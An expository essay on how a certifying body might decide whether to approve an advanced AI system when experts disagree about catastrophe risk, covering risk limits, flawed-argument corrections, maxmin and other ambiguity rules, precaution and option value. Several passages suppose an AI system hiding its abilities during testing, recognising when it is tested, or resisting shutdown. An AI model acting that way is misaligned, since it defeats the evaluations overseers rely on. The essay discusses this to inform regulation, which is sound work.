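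The law does not set a maximum probability either. California defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from one incident, but does not limit how probable that harm may be. The European code leaves each company to define its own tiers of acceptable risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but this does not limit the probability of catastrophe if the company's framework sets no maximum.

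Anthropic argues in its defence that AI is developing too fast to specify in detail which tests will show that a danger threshold has been passed. This justifies doubting precise measurements more than it justifies leaving the goal unstated. Stelling and colleagues point out that an explicit limit lets outsiders notice when a company weakens its standards. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that because society has not agreed on a tolerable risk from AI, developers can use the language of safety engineering for claims that nobody can verify.

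### How firm can a very low estimate be?

A body that adopted Russell's limit would need experts to support a figure such as one in 100 million. Ord and colleagues explain why that is so hard. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

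The expert's report gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound. The body must also consider how likely the argument is to be wrong, and how likely disaster would be if it is.

In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall probability, and the possibility of a sound one adds almost nothing. The overall probability is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

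A one-in-a-thousand chance that a scientific argument is flawed is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Experts make serious mistakes even when they know that lives are at stake. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

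An even closer case is the safety report for an earlier particle collider at Brookhaven, New York. It relied partly on a calculation that put the risk of converting the Earth into "strange matter" below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, when nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had not survived. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected calculation gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year, but the people who approved the experiment had no way of knowing that the flaw was harmless.

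Later claims were even lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of a chance of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small reflects the physicist's confidence in the theory, but the main uncertainty is whether the theory applies.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning wouldn't forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which it could, so they consider not dropping the pencil just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. They also accept that their argument may be wrong. Even with a 90% chance that the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% would raise the overall figure to about one in 10 million.

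### Scrutinising the optimists

The same formula applies to experts who consider an AI catastrophe almost impossible. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists Yann LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%. Suppose an expert on the panel goes further and says one in a million, on the grounds that AI systems are tools with no goals of their own. The body thinks there is a 10% chance that this argument fails, and that the risk would then be 5%, the same as D's estimate. It should therefore treat the expert's view as supporting

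0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Treating Expert A's 0.1% in the same way gives 0.59%. The two reported probabilities differ by a factor of a thousand, but they are almost the same after allowing for the possible flaw. If the risk given a flaw is 5%, the body can justify a figure of one in a million only if the chance of a flaw is below 1 in 50,000. It is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a theory about systems that do not exist yet.

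This correction matters most under the geometric pool, because that pool is sensitive to estimates near zero. If A said one in a billion, the panel's geometric pool would be 0.1%, and the body would certify at the 1.6% limit. Replacing A's figure with 0.5% would raise the pool to 2.6%, and the body would refuse. The linear pool is about 11% in both cases.

Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers very high estimates just as it raises very low ones. With the same 10% chance of a flaw and the same 5% risk if there is one, Yampolskiy's 99.99% falls to 90.5%, which is still far above every limit in the first table. Optimists and pessimists therefore deserve the same scrutiny, but when the limit is low, an optimist's mistake is more likely to change the decision. The 1997 earthquake guidance focuses on high estimates, which suits a mean, but a body that uses the geometric pool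 should check the low ones at least as carefully.

The body should first ask whether each expert's reported probability already allows for the chance that the expert is wrong. If it does, the body should not apply the correction again. Experts can still disagree when they use the formula. A might say that the risk would be only 0.2% even if the argument failed, while E might say 50%. But the body can at least use the formula to require an expert who reports one in a million to explain what would happen if their main assumption were false.

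A developer can better support a low estimate by offering several independent arguments, as the physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably lose their electric charge only if physics were stranger than expected, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The equivalent for AI is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls such cases an aspiration and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

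According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for advanced AI typically include arguments that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it would not try. If each argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million. But a system that hid its abilities during testing could make all three fail at once. If the chance of that is one in a thousand, the chance that all three fail is at least that high, and adding more tests that the system could fool in the same way would not lower it.

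## When should the most pessimistic credible estimate decide?

Even with a limit on the acceptable probability of catastrophe, the certifying body must decide which probability to compare with that limit. It can pool the experts' estimates into a single figure only if it can say how much weight each expert deserves. If it cannot, it may prefer to act on the highest estimate it considers credible. On the example panel, that is E's 50%, provided that E is credible.

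### Ellsberg's urn

Economists call a choice ambiguous when people don't know the probabilities of its outcomes. Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Many people prefer the first urn whether they are betting on red or on black.

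No single set of probabilities explains these preferences. Someone who avoids the second urn both when betting on red and when betting on black would have to think each is less than 50% likely there, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

Some philosophers would call this a mistake. John Broome, writing about climate policy, advises people who lack firm probabilities to keep using expected value and estimate the probabilities as best they can. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill quote this advice in *Climate Change Assessments* but reply that a single number can leave out information a decision-maker needs. In one of their examples, all the coin experts in a group put the chance of heads at one half. In another, half the experts say zero and half say one. The average is 50% in both cases, but it deserves more confidence when the experts agree. The example panel's linear pool of 11.3% has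 the same weakness, since it would be the same if all five experts had said 11.3%.

### The maxmin rule

The best-known rule for ambiguous choices is maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, put on a formal footing in 1989. The decision-maker starts with a set of probabilities, C, instead of one. The value of an act f is

V(f) = the minimum, over every p in C, of EUₚ(f),

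where EUₚ(f) is the act's expected utility if p is correct. The decision-maker chooses the act with the highest V. If C includes every possible mixture of balls in Ellsberg's second urn, the worst case for a bet on either colour is a certain loss. The first urn gives an expected $50 whichever colour you choose, so the rule prefers it.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if by this rule. The most distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, requires that if you are indifferent between two acts, you like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. You can see its appeal in the second urn, where tossing a fair coin to choose your colour gives you a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains.

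In the theorem, C comes from the decision-maker's own choices and need not include the five experts' estimates. If the certifying body uses those estimates as C, it has to justify doing so separately.

With L = 20B, the expected value of certifying is (1 − 21p)B, and the value of refusing is zero whatever p is.

| Expert | Probability | Expected value of certifying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | +0.98B |
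| B | 0.5% | +0.90B |
| C | 1% | +0.79B |
| D | 5% | −0.05B |
| E | 50% | −9.5B |

The worst case for certifying is −9.5B, so the body refuses under this rule. If it decides that E is not credible, the worst case becomes D's −0.05B. The body still refuses, but it would certify if D's estimate were 4.7% instead of 5%.

When L is between B and 19B, maxmin requires refusal if E's estimate is in the set of credible estimates and certification if it isn't. Whoever decides which experts are credible then effectively decides whether to certify.

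A certifying body could avoid relying on the worst case by acting only when every estimate favours the same act. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. On the panel, neither act passes the first test, because A, B and C favour certifying while D and E favour refusing. Maxmin, which applies the second test, always gives an answer, but here the answer is to refuse, which three of the five experts would reject on their own figures.

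### Giving the worst case less than full weight

Maxmin ignores everything except the worst case. A rule associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz also considers the best one. It values an act at

α × (worst expected value) + (1 − α) × (best expected value),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the body's caution. For the panel this is −9.5αB + 0.98(1 − α)B, which is negative once α exceeds about 9%. A body with only a little caution would therefore refuse. Without E, it would refuse only if α were above 95%.

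This rule is easy to apply because, as *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out, it works directly from the set of probabilities and needs no weights on them. But for a yes-or-no certification, it is equivalent to a linear pool of A and E alone, with a weight of α on E. The estimates from B, C and D have no effect unless one of them becomes the new extreme.

Minimax regret, another alternative, counts what the body would lose by refusing a safe system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes it as choosing the act whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is the shortfall from the best act available in the circumstances. Certifying is 9.5B worse than refusing if E is right, while refusing is 0.98B worse than certifying if A is right, so the body should refuse. Without E, the greatest regret from certifying is 0.05B, and the body should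 certify.

Supporters of minimax regret like that it gives some weight to lost benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replies that taking precautions means avoiding the worst outcomes, so maxmin is the precautionary rule. For this panel, this disagreement matters only if the body excludes E.

A more flexible approach comes from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. The body gives each expert a weight wᵢ, works out the expected value xᵢ of certifying on that expert's figure, and adds up

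w₁φ(x₁) + w₂φ(x₂) + … + wₙφ(xₙ).

If φ were a straight line, this would be the linear pool. A cautious body uses a curve that falls more steeply as the expected value gets worse, so that a possible −9.5B counts for more than it would in the linear pool. One such curve is φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where x is in multiples of B and a larger a means a stronger aversion to ambiguity. If the other four experts share the remaining weight equally, the body refuses once E's weight passes these levels.

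| Aversion to ambiguity (a) | Weight on E above which the body refuses |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear pool) | 6.4% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.23% |
| 1 | 0.003% |

*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (2019) notes that the smooth model becomes practically the same as maxmin when aversion is strong enough. When a is above about 28, the body refuses even if it puts no weight on E, because D's −0.05B is enough.

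The smooth model's main advantage is that it uses the weights to express how uncertain the body is and φ to express how much it dislikes uncertainty. Two members who disagree about a certification can then find out which of these they disagree about. In 2010 the economist Larry Epstein published thought experiments that he saw as a problem for the model, but the model's creators reply in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the experiments show some of its strengths over maxmin.

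Bradley and colleagues make the more practical objection that a decision-maker who can't settle on a precise probability will probably find it no easier to settle on precise weights for several probabilities. At a = 0.5, the body certifies if E's weight is 0.2% and refuses if it is 0.3%, and nobody could say which of those weights E deserves.

### Raising the standard with the stakes

Brian Hill's rule doesn't require such weights. The body only has to nest sets of probabilities, from a narrow set around its best estimate to a wide one that it is very confident includes the truth. The higher the stakes, the wider the set it must use. It can then apply maxmin or Hurwicz's rule to that set. For the example panel, the sets might look like this.

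| Stakes | Probabilities the body considers | Worst case for certifying | Decision with maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | +0.79B | Certify |
| Medium | 0.5% to 5% | −0.05B | Refuse |
| High | 0.1% to 50% | −9.5B | Refuse |

The possible loss L is 20 times the gain B in every row, and only the absolute amounts change. In the first row, B might be $1 million and L a $20 million service outage. Expected value and ordinary maxmin lead to the same decision at every scale, because multiplying L and B by the same number does not change their ratio. Bradley and colleagues think it reasonable to be more cautious about building a nuclear plant near a town than about riding a bus without a ticket, even if the ratio of possible loss to gain is the same.

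They call Hill's proposal a schema rather than a specific model because someone must still decide how to measure the stakes and how fast the required confidence should rise with them. These choices may not matter much for catastrophe, since human extinction would be at the top of any scale and the certifying body would therefore use its widest set of probabilities.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, already reports many findings in a suitable form. It gives a range of probabilities and one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high, based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. In its fifth assessment, it concluded with high confidence that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would probably warm the world by 1.5°C to 4.5°C in the long run. It put the chance of more than 6°C of warming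 at no more than 10%, but with only medium confidence. A government making a decision that requires high confidence can't rely on that 10% and must allow for a larger chance of extreme warming.

The same distinction would help a certifying body, because an estimate of "below 1%, with medium confidence" may be good enough for a limited trial but not for an irreversible deployment.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not coherently apply a related proposal by Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, and that trying to do so might mislead readers. Their 2025 paper, *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, attributes these objections to misunderstandings. It defends giving up precision to gain confidence, and adds that the IPCC's sixth assessment used a version of one of the disputed procedures. The IPCC's use of it is good evidence that assessors can follow such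 a procedure, but not that doing so leads to better decisions.

### Pooling that keeps a set

The pooling methods described earlier reduce the panel's estimates to one number. In 2018, Rush Stewart and Ignacio Ojea Quintana studied an alternative that keeps a set of probabilities for the group. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, the simplest version keeps only the experts' five estimates. Another keeps every weighted average of them, which on the example panel means every probability from 0.1% to 50%. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued for keeping all the averages on the grounds that no single compromise is uniquely rational when experts disagree.

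Keeping a set of probabilities avoids a conflict that no single number can avoid. If a reassuring test leads every expert to divide their odds of catastrophe by three, the range becomes 0.03% to 25%, whether the body pools before or after the test. With the linear pool, that order determined whether the body certified. Both kinds of set also preserve unanimous opinions and satisfy eventwise independence, and neither makes any expert a dictator.

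Only the set of five separate estimates also preserves judgements of independence. In the earlier example of two safeguards, a set that includes averages contains the linear pool, under which one safeguard is more likely to fail if the other does, although neither expert believes this.

An accuracy argument also supports the wider set. Pettigrew proved that for any figure outside the range of weighted averages, there is another figure that every expert expects to be more accurate. For example, all five panel members would expect 50% to be more accurate than 60%. The proof gives no reason to prefer one figure inside the range to another. Elkin and Pettigrew report that nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to score a set of probabilities for accuracy, so a body that reported sets would find it hard to build a track record.

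The largest problem is that these sets include every opinion, however poor. An extremist who knows the group will keep a set can stretch it to 1–99% with one unsupported answer. Elkin and Pettigrew would like to give such a person little or no weight, but this kind of pooling has no weights to adjust, so the body has to exclude bad estimates before it forms the set.

### Who counts as credible?

The standard for inclusion should be low. Suppose the body thinks the chance of catastrophe is 50% if E's argument is right and 1% if it is wrong. On expected value alone, it should refuse certification if the argument has more than a 7.7% chance of being right. A 10% chance would therefore be enough to refuse, though many people would dismiss an argument they thought that unlikely to be right.

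The standard should also depend on the limit. If E's argument has a 1% chance of being right, it adds about half a percentage point to the overall risk. That is tolerable if the limit is 4.8%, but it is five times a limit of 0.1%.

Qualifications are the easiest thing to check, and checking them can exclude people who don't know the subject, but it doesn't help much with disputes among those who do. Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, yet their estimates are near opposite ends of the range. Cooke also found that citations and status do not predict good forecasting, which is another reason not to exclude E for being less eminent than A.

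A better test is whether E can describe the steps by which this system could cause a catastrophe. This separates a specific concern from the bare possibility that anything might be fatal, even dropping a pencil, an example from Ord and colleagues. E might say that a safeguard works only if the system can't tell when people are testing it, and that this system can tell. The body shouldn't demand every detail, because a system more capable than its overseers might find a method none of them had thought of.

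A mechanism shows that catastrophe is possible, but not that it is 50% likely. The philosopher David Resnik would judge a threat's plausibility by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and precedent (set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), but he accepts that a plausible threat may be almost certain not to happen. E and D could agree on the mechanism but disagree about how likely one step is. The body should therefore ask E to defend both the mechanism and the probability E gives each step.

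The body can also check what E's theory implies about current systems against the evidence, just as the US Department of Energy could compare its fifth earthquake expert's model with recorded shaking. If E expected the system to resist shutdown in tests and it did not, E needs to explain why. E may reply that a deceptive system would behave well in tests. That could be true, but if good behaviour can't count against the theory, such behaviour isn't evidence for the theory either, and E's 50% needs some other support.

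Finally, other experts can review the argument. The body should ask those who think of AI as a tool to identify a specific error in E's reasoning, so that they do not dismiss it without examining it. It could also have the reviewers assess the argument before they learn E's probability, since they may otherwise judge the reasoning by whether they like its conclusion.

Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, ask how anyone can defend precaution while also accepting that people may ignore negligible risks. Even a careful body may find the two hard to reconcile, because doubts about E's argument make the risk look smaller and so easier to ignore, but such uncertainty is also the usual reason for precaution. If the body sets its standard of credibility before it hears the experts, it can at least avoid choosing whichever response suits the decision it already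 prefers.

### The precautionary principle

Many laws and treaties contain some form of precautionary principle, which calls for guarding against serious harm before there is proof of it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 goes further and places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A certification requirement does the same, because it forbids development or deployment until someone shows that the system is safe. Neither the Rio Declaration nor the Wingspread Statement says how plausible a threat must be for the principle to apply.

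The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a more exact version in 2006, using conditions that John Rawls had proposed for maximin. In his version, people should guard against the worst case when they have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, face an unacceptable outcome if things go wrong, and are considering only realistic threats. In his example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you knew nothing about the probabilities, it would be sensible to give up the chance of an extra $50.

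For the example panel, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. The body can reasonably care little about B if the system would only do existing work somewhat faster, but not if it would cure common diseases. Critics also question whether the conditions capture what people mean by precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match our intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that ranking precautionary principles by strength makes little sense.

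In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who has both defended and attacked precaution, gives three reasons for measures against worst cases. People underrate the expected value of catastrophic losses, politicians put off costs whose benefits will come much later, and known probabilities differ from unknown ones. The first two are good reasons for the body to calculate expected value properly, but they don't require it to use maxmin instead. Only the third supports a different rule. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a related principle of Sunstein's to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat.

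Sunstein's later essay *‘We simply do not know’* objects that Gardiner's condition about gains makes the principle almost trivial, because anyone would remove a possible catastrophe if doing so cost nothing. Real precautions are expensive, and a society that spent heavily to eliminate one uncertain catastrophe might have nothing left for other serious hazards, including some that were 90% likely. The essay also notes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers used to illustrate maxmin, now look dated as examples.

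Sunstein nevertheless thinks maxmin makes sense under three conditions. The worst case under one option must be much worse than under the other, the possible gains must not differ enormously, and playing safe must not itself cause extreme losses. The example panel meets the first condition if E is credible. Without E, certifying is only 0.05B worse than refusing in the worst case, while refusing could give up 0.98B. The case for letting the most pessimistic estimate decide is then very weak, even though refusing is still the maxmin choice.

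Daniel Steel's *The precaution controversy* distinguishes three forms of precaution: a rule for choosing acts, a standard of evidence that a technology must meet before people treat it as safe, and a meta-rule that rejects any decision rule that makes uncertainty an excuse for doing nothing about a serious threat. A certifying body could adopt the standard of evidence without adopting maxmin. For example, it might refuse to count any estimate below 1% unless two independent arguments support it, and then use expected value.

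### A veto for one person

Maxmin gives E a veto, and larger panels make this worse. Suppose one expert in twenty would give an estimate as high as E's. A panel of five has a 23% chance of including such an expert, and a panel of fifty has a 92% chance. Opponents of a system could therefore block it by asking for more experts, and its developer would want as few as possible. The average estimate doesn't tend to rise with the size of the panel.

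The body can reduce the problem by counting arguments instead of people. Fifty experts may have only three or four distinct reasons for expecting catastrophe, and adding another person who repeats one of them changes nothing. Certification can then be blocked only by an argument that has survived review, which is easier to defend than letting the most worried expert block it. E also has less reason to exaggerate, because under maxmin 5% and 99% both block certification at a 4.8% limit. However, C could block it by raising an estimate of 1% to 5%, so the body needs to check modest estimates near the limit as carefully as extreme ones.

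The rule also ignores how many experts hold each estimate. The result is the same whether one expert says 50% and four say 0.1%, or all five say 50%. Supporters of maxmin can reply that the body already considers how many experts hold a view when it decides who is credible, and that a majority proves little if its members all learned the same theory. But then even more depends on the decision about who is credible, which was already difficult.

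A compromise would be to let caution depend on which experts disagree. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) describes a rule for a decision-maker who trusts two of four experts much more than the others. If the two trusted experts give 20% and 80%, the decision-maker becomes averse to ambiguity. If only the two less trusted experts disagree, the decision-maker does not become averse to ambiguity and may even welcome it. A certifying body could reasonably use the most pessimistic estimate when its most trusted experts are far apart. Welcoming ambiguity about extinction because it comes from less trusted experts would be much harder to justify.

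### When refusing has its own worst case

The calculations so far give refusing a value of zero under every estimate, as though it could do no harm. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein says the most serious problem with the precautionary principle is that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, if people consider the worst case for each. Maxmin avoids this paralysis by picking the option with the least bad worst case, but the body must then work out the worst case for refusing.

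If the body refuses, a less careful rival may deploy a similar system. Suppose E, the panel's most pessimistic member, gives that system a 60% chance of catastrophe, compared with 50% for the system under review. The rival's system then has an expected value of −11.6B. If the chance that the rival goes ahead is r, refusing has an expected value of −11.6rB, which is worse than the −9.5B from certifying once r exceeds 82%. Maxmin would then certify the system under review.

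This argument works only if certifying the first system stops the rival. Suppose instead that the rival has a 90% chance of going ahead whatever the body decides, and that the two systems' failures are independent. Refusing leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe, and certifying raises it to 77%. A developer who says that someone worse will go first should therefore have to show how certification would prevent that.

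The race to human-level AI is a stronger argument for a rule that binds every developer, such as the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, than for approving whichever developer applies first. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers keep racing even when the risk of an existential catastrophe rises, because a developer who expects to suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it gains little safety by holding back alone.

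Refusing could also mean losing cures. The benefit B already includes ordinary medical gains, but under maxmin the body must also consider how bad things could get without them. Suppose a disease might cause a loss as large as L, and only the system could prevent it. With E's estimate in the set, refusing has a worse worst case than certifying only if the credible chance of that disease is above 47.5%. Without E, the most pessimistic expert, the threshold is 0.25%, so even a remote chance of the disease can be enough for maxmin to favor certifying.

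Few diseases threaten a loss on that scale. If only lives count and the world population is eight billion, a cure would have to save 80 million people to offset a 1% chance of extinction, and four billion to offset E's 50%. These comparisons assume that refusing loses the cure for good. If the body can reconsider later, the only lives lost may be those of people who die because of the delay.

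## How does irreversibility change the decision?

A body that refuses to certify today can still certify next year, but it cannot undo a catastrophe that follows a mistaken certification. The comparisons so far have mostly been between certifying now and refusing for good. If the body can also wait and learn more before deciding, the best choice depends on how the experts disagree as well as on their pooled estimate.

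### Option value

Economists first worked out this argument for land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that people could develop but never restore, when nobody yet knew how much it would be worth undeveloped. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. If the planners wait, they can still build the road after learning that hardly anyone cares about the forests, but once they build it, they can't restore the forests even if they learn that people prized them.

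Planners often replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value and then choose. Henry proved that planners who do this make irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no aversion to risk. This shortcut leaves out option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. According to the OECD, this gain requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

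A certifying body takes the same shortcut when it pools its experts' estimates into one probability and compares that with the break-even probability.

### A two-period example

Suppose again that L = 20B, so the break-even probability is 4.8%. The body thinks there is a 5% chance that E is right and the risk is 50%. Otherwise it accepts the average of the other four estimates, 1.65%. The pooled probability is

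0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 1.65% = 4.1%,

which is low enough to certify. But suppose the body could instead wait a year, by which time research would show which view was right. The delay would cost a tenth of whatever payoff followed.

| Act | Value if E is right | Value if the others are right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify now | −9.5B | +0.65B | +0.15B |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
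| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 (refuse) | +0.59B (certify) | +0.56B |

Waiting is worth almost four times as much as certifying now, because it avoids deployment in the one case in twenty where E is right. If the body waited but learned nothing, it would certify a year late and get only 0.13B, so the other 0.43B of waiting's value is option value.

If all five experts said 4.1%, certifying now would again be worth 0.15B. But learning which expert was right would tell the body nothing, so waiting to find out would only bring a small loss, though testing the system itself might still help. The body should therefore certify with this panel and wait with the other, even though their pooled probabilities are the same. It can't make that distinction if it keeps only the pooled figure.

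If the body can wait, it should do so when E has more than a 0.7% chance of being right, whereas refusing on expected value alone requires a 6.4% chance.

Option value also counts against permanent refusal. If the body gives E a fifth of the weight, the pooled probability is 11.3%, which is too high to certify, but waiting is worth 0.47B while refusing permanently is worth nothing.

### When waiting stops paying

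In this example, waiting is better than certifying now until the delay removes 77% of the payoff. If each year of delay removed a tenth of the remaining payoff, the certifying body could wait 13 years for its answer. Both figures assume that delay shrinks the possible loss as well as the benefit, which treats a later catastrophe as less important. If delay shrinks only the benefit, waiting stops being better once about half the benefit is gone.

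The assumption that the body would certainly learn the truth by waiting is more doubtful. If it learns nothing, its probability is still 4.1% and it certifies late. The table shows how likely the body must be to learn the truth for waiting to be the better choice.

| Share of the payoff lost to delay | Chance of learning the truth needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 31% |
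| 75% | 92% |

Research usually produces evidence rather than a final answer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, imagines safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk of catastrophe. In the example, the system would fail such a test half the time if E is right, and 1.65% of the time if the others are. Waiting for one test, and certifying only if the system passes, is worth 0.34B, which is more than twice the value of certifying now, even though the test is crude.

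The body may also have to take some risk to learn which view is right. Suppose a limited trial would reveal this, but would carry a tenth of the risk of full deployment and produce no benefit itself. With the same loss from delay, running the trial first is worth 0.48B. Running it first is better than certifying at once as long as the trial carries less than about half the risk of full deployment.

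### Does the prospect of learning always favour caution?

The simplest case is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to build a road. If people instead choose how much of something to do, expecting to learn more can make them less cautious at first. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a condition for telling whether it makes them more or less cautious.

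Let x be the amount of an activity that people choose now, π the probability they will assign to some state of the world once more evidence is in, and J(x, π) the best expected value they can then achieve. Epstein's condition concerns the slope of J with respect to x, which measures how much a little more activity now would help or hurt later. Expecting better information lowers the best x if this slope is a concave function of π and raises it if the slope is convex. If it is neither, the effect can go either way. This is because better evidence spreads the possible values of π further apart, which lowers the average of a concave function and raises the average of a convex one.

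A town's use of a pesticide illustrates the less cautious case. Suppose the soil can safely absorb either one tonne or three tonnes over two years, with equal probability, and exceeding the limit would ruin the soil. The town values each year's use by its logarithm, so it prefers to spread the use evenly. If it will never learn the limit, it should use half a tonne each year. If it will learn the limit after the first year, it should use 0.63 tonnes then, because it may well have more to use in the second.

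Later work has refined Epstein's result. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* found that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. *Option Value and Flexibility* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for it to hold, in terms of a model's basic ingredients.

In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a good whose use may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. They found that expected scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence (their tendency to save more when the future is uncertain) is more than twice their aversion to risk. With the most common utility functions, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below 1, but many economists assume a higher value.

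Gollier and Treich (2003) review this research in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* and identify conditions under which the precautionary principle is economically efficient. They are more sceptical in *Option Value and Precaution*. There they conclude that the principle's underlying intuition, that more uncertainty calls for more flexibility, has a weak economic basis because other effects can interfere.

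The two-period example, in which the body makes a yes-or-no choice by expected value, still holds despite these results. The results matter more if the body also decides how widely a developer may deploy the system. Even then, the town in the pesticide example is bolder only within safe limits, since it never uses more than one tonne before it knows how much the soil can take. Similarly, a certifying body could be relaxed about limited uses that every expert, including E, considers safe.

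### Economic models of AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy that can switch to a faster-growing technology one sector at a time. The technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a disaster would do more damage if the technology had become more capable. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. The longer no disaster happens, the more confident people become that none will.

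In their numerical example, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The log-odds of disaster fall by 0.05 for each year without one, lowering the probability from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8.

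A better technology should spread more slowly, because faster growth makes a disaster more damaging and makes the long-run gains so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. Firms that bear only part of the damage would adopt the technology too early. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* similarly explains why precaution is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider taxing the technology's use, or banning it in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

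A certifying body can take only limited guidance from the model, because it assumes that the economy survives the disaster and that people learn about the risk at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) changes the second assumption so that people learn only through use, and finds that this generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Learning through use suits harms such as disinformation, which people can observe and correct, but not extinction, because nobody could act on what was learned.

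*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) considers a developer who learns about the technology privately and wants to go further than the regulator would. The regulator does not know what the developer will learn, or how fast, and wants the rule that does best in the worst case. The best such rule is a fixed fee, no further tax on development, and a hard limit at which the developer must stop.

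The limit guards against "weak optimism". Each period without a disaster makes the developer just confident enough to continue, though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. Without a hard limit, the regulator's worst-case losses can grow without bound. A regulator that is also learning should raise or lower the limit, but only as its own beliefs change. This suggests that a certification body should issue permits for a limited scale of deployment and extend them only on evidence it has examined itself.

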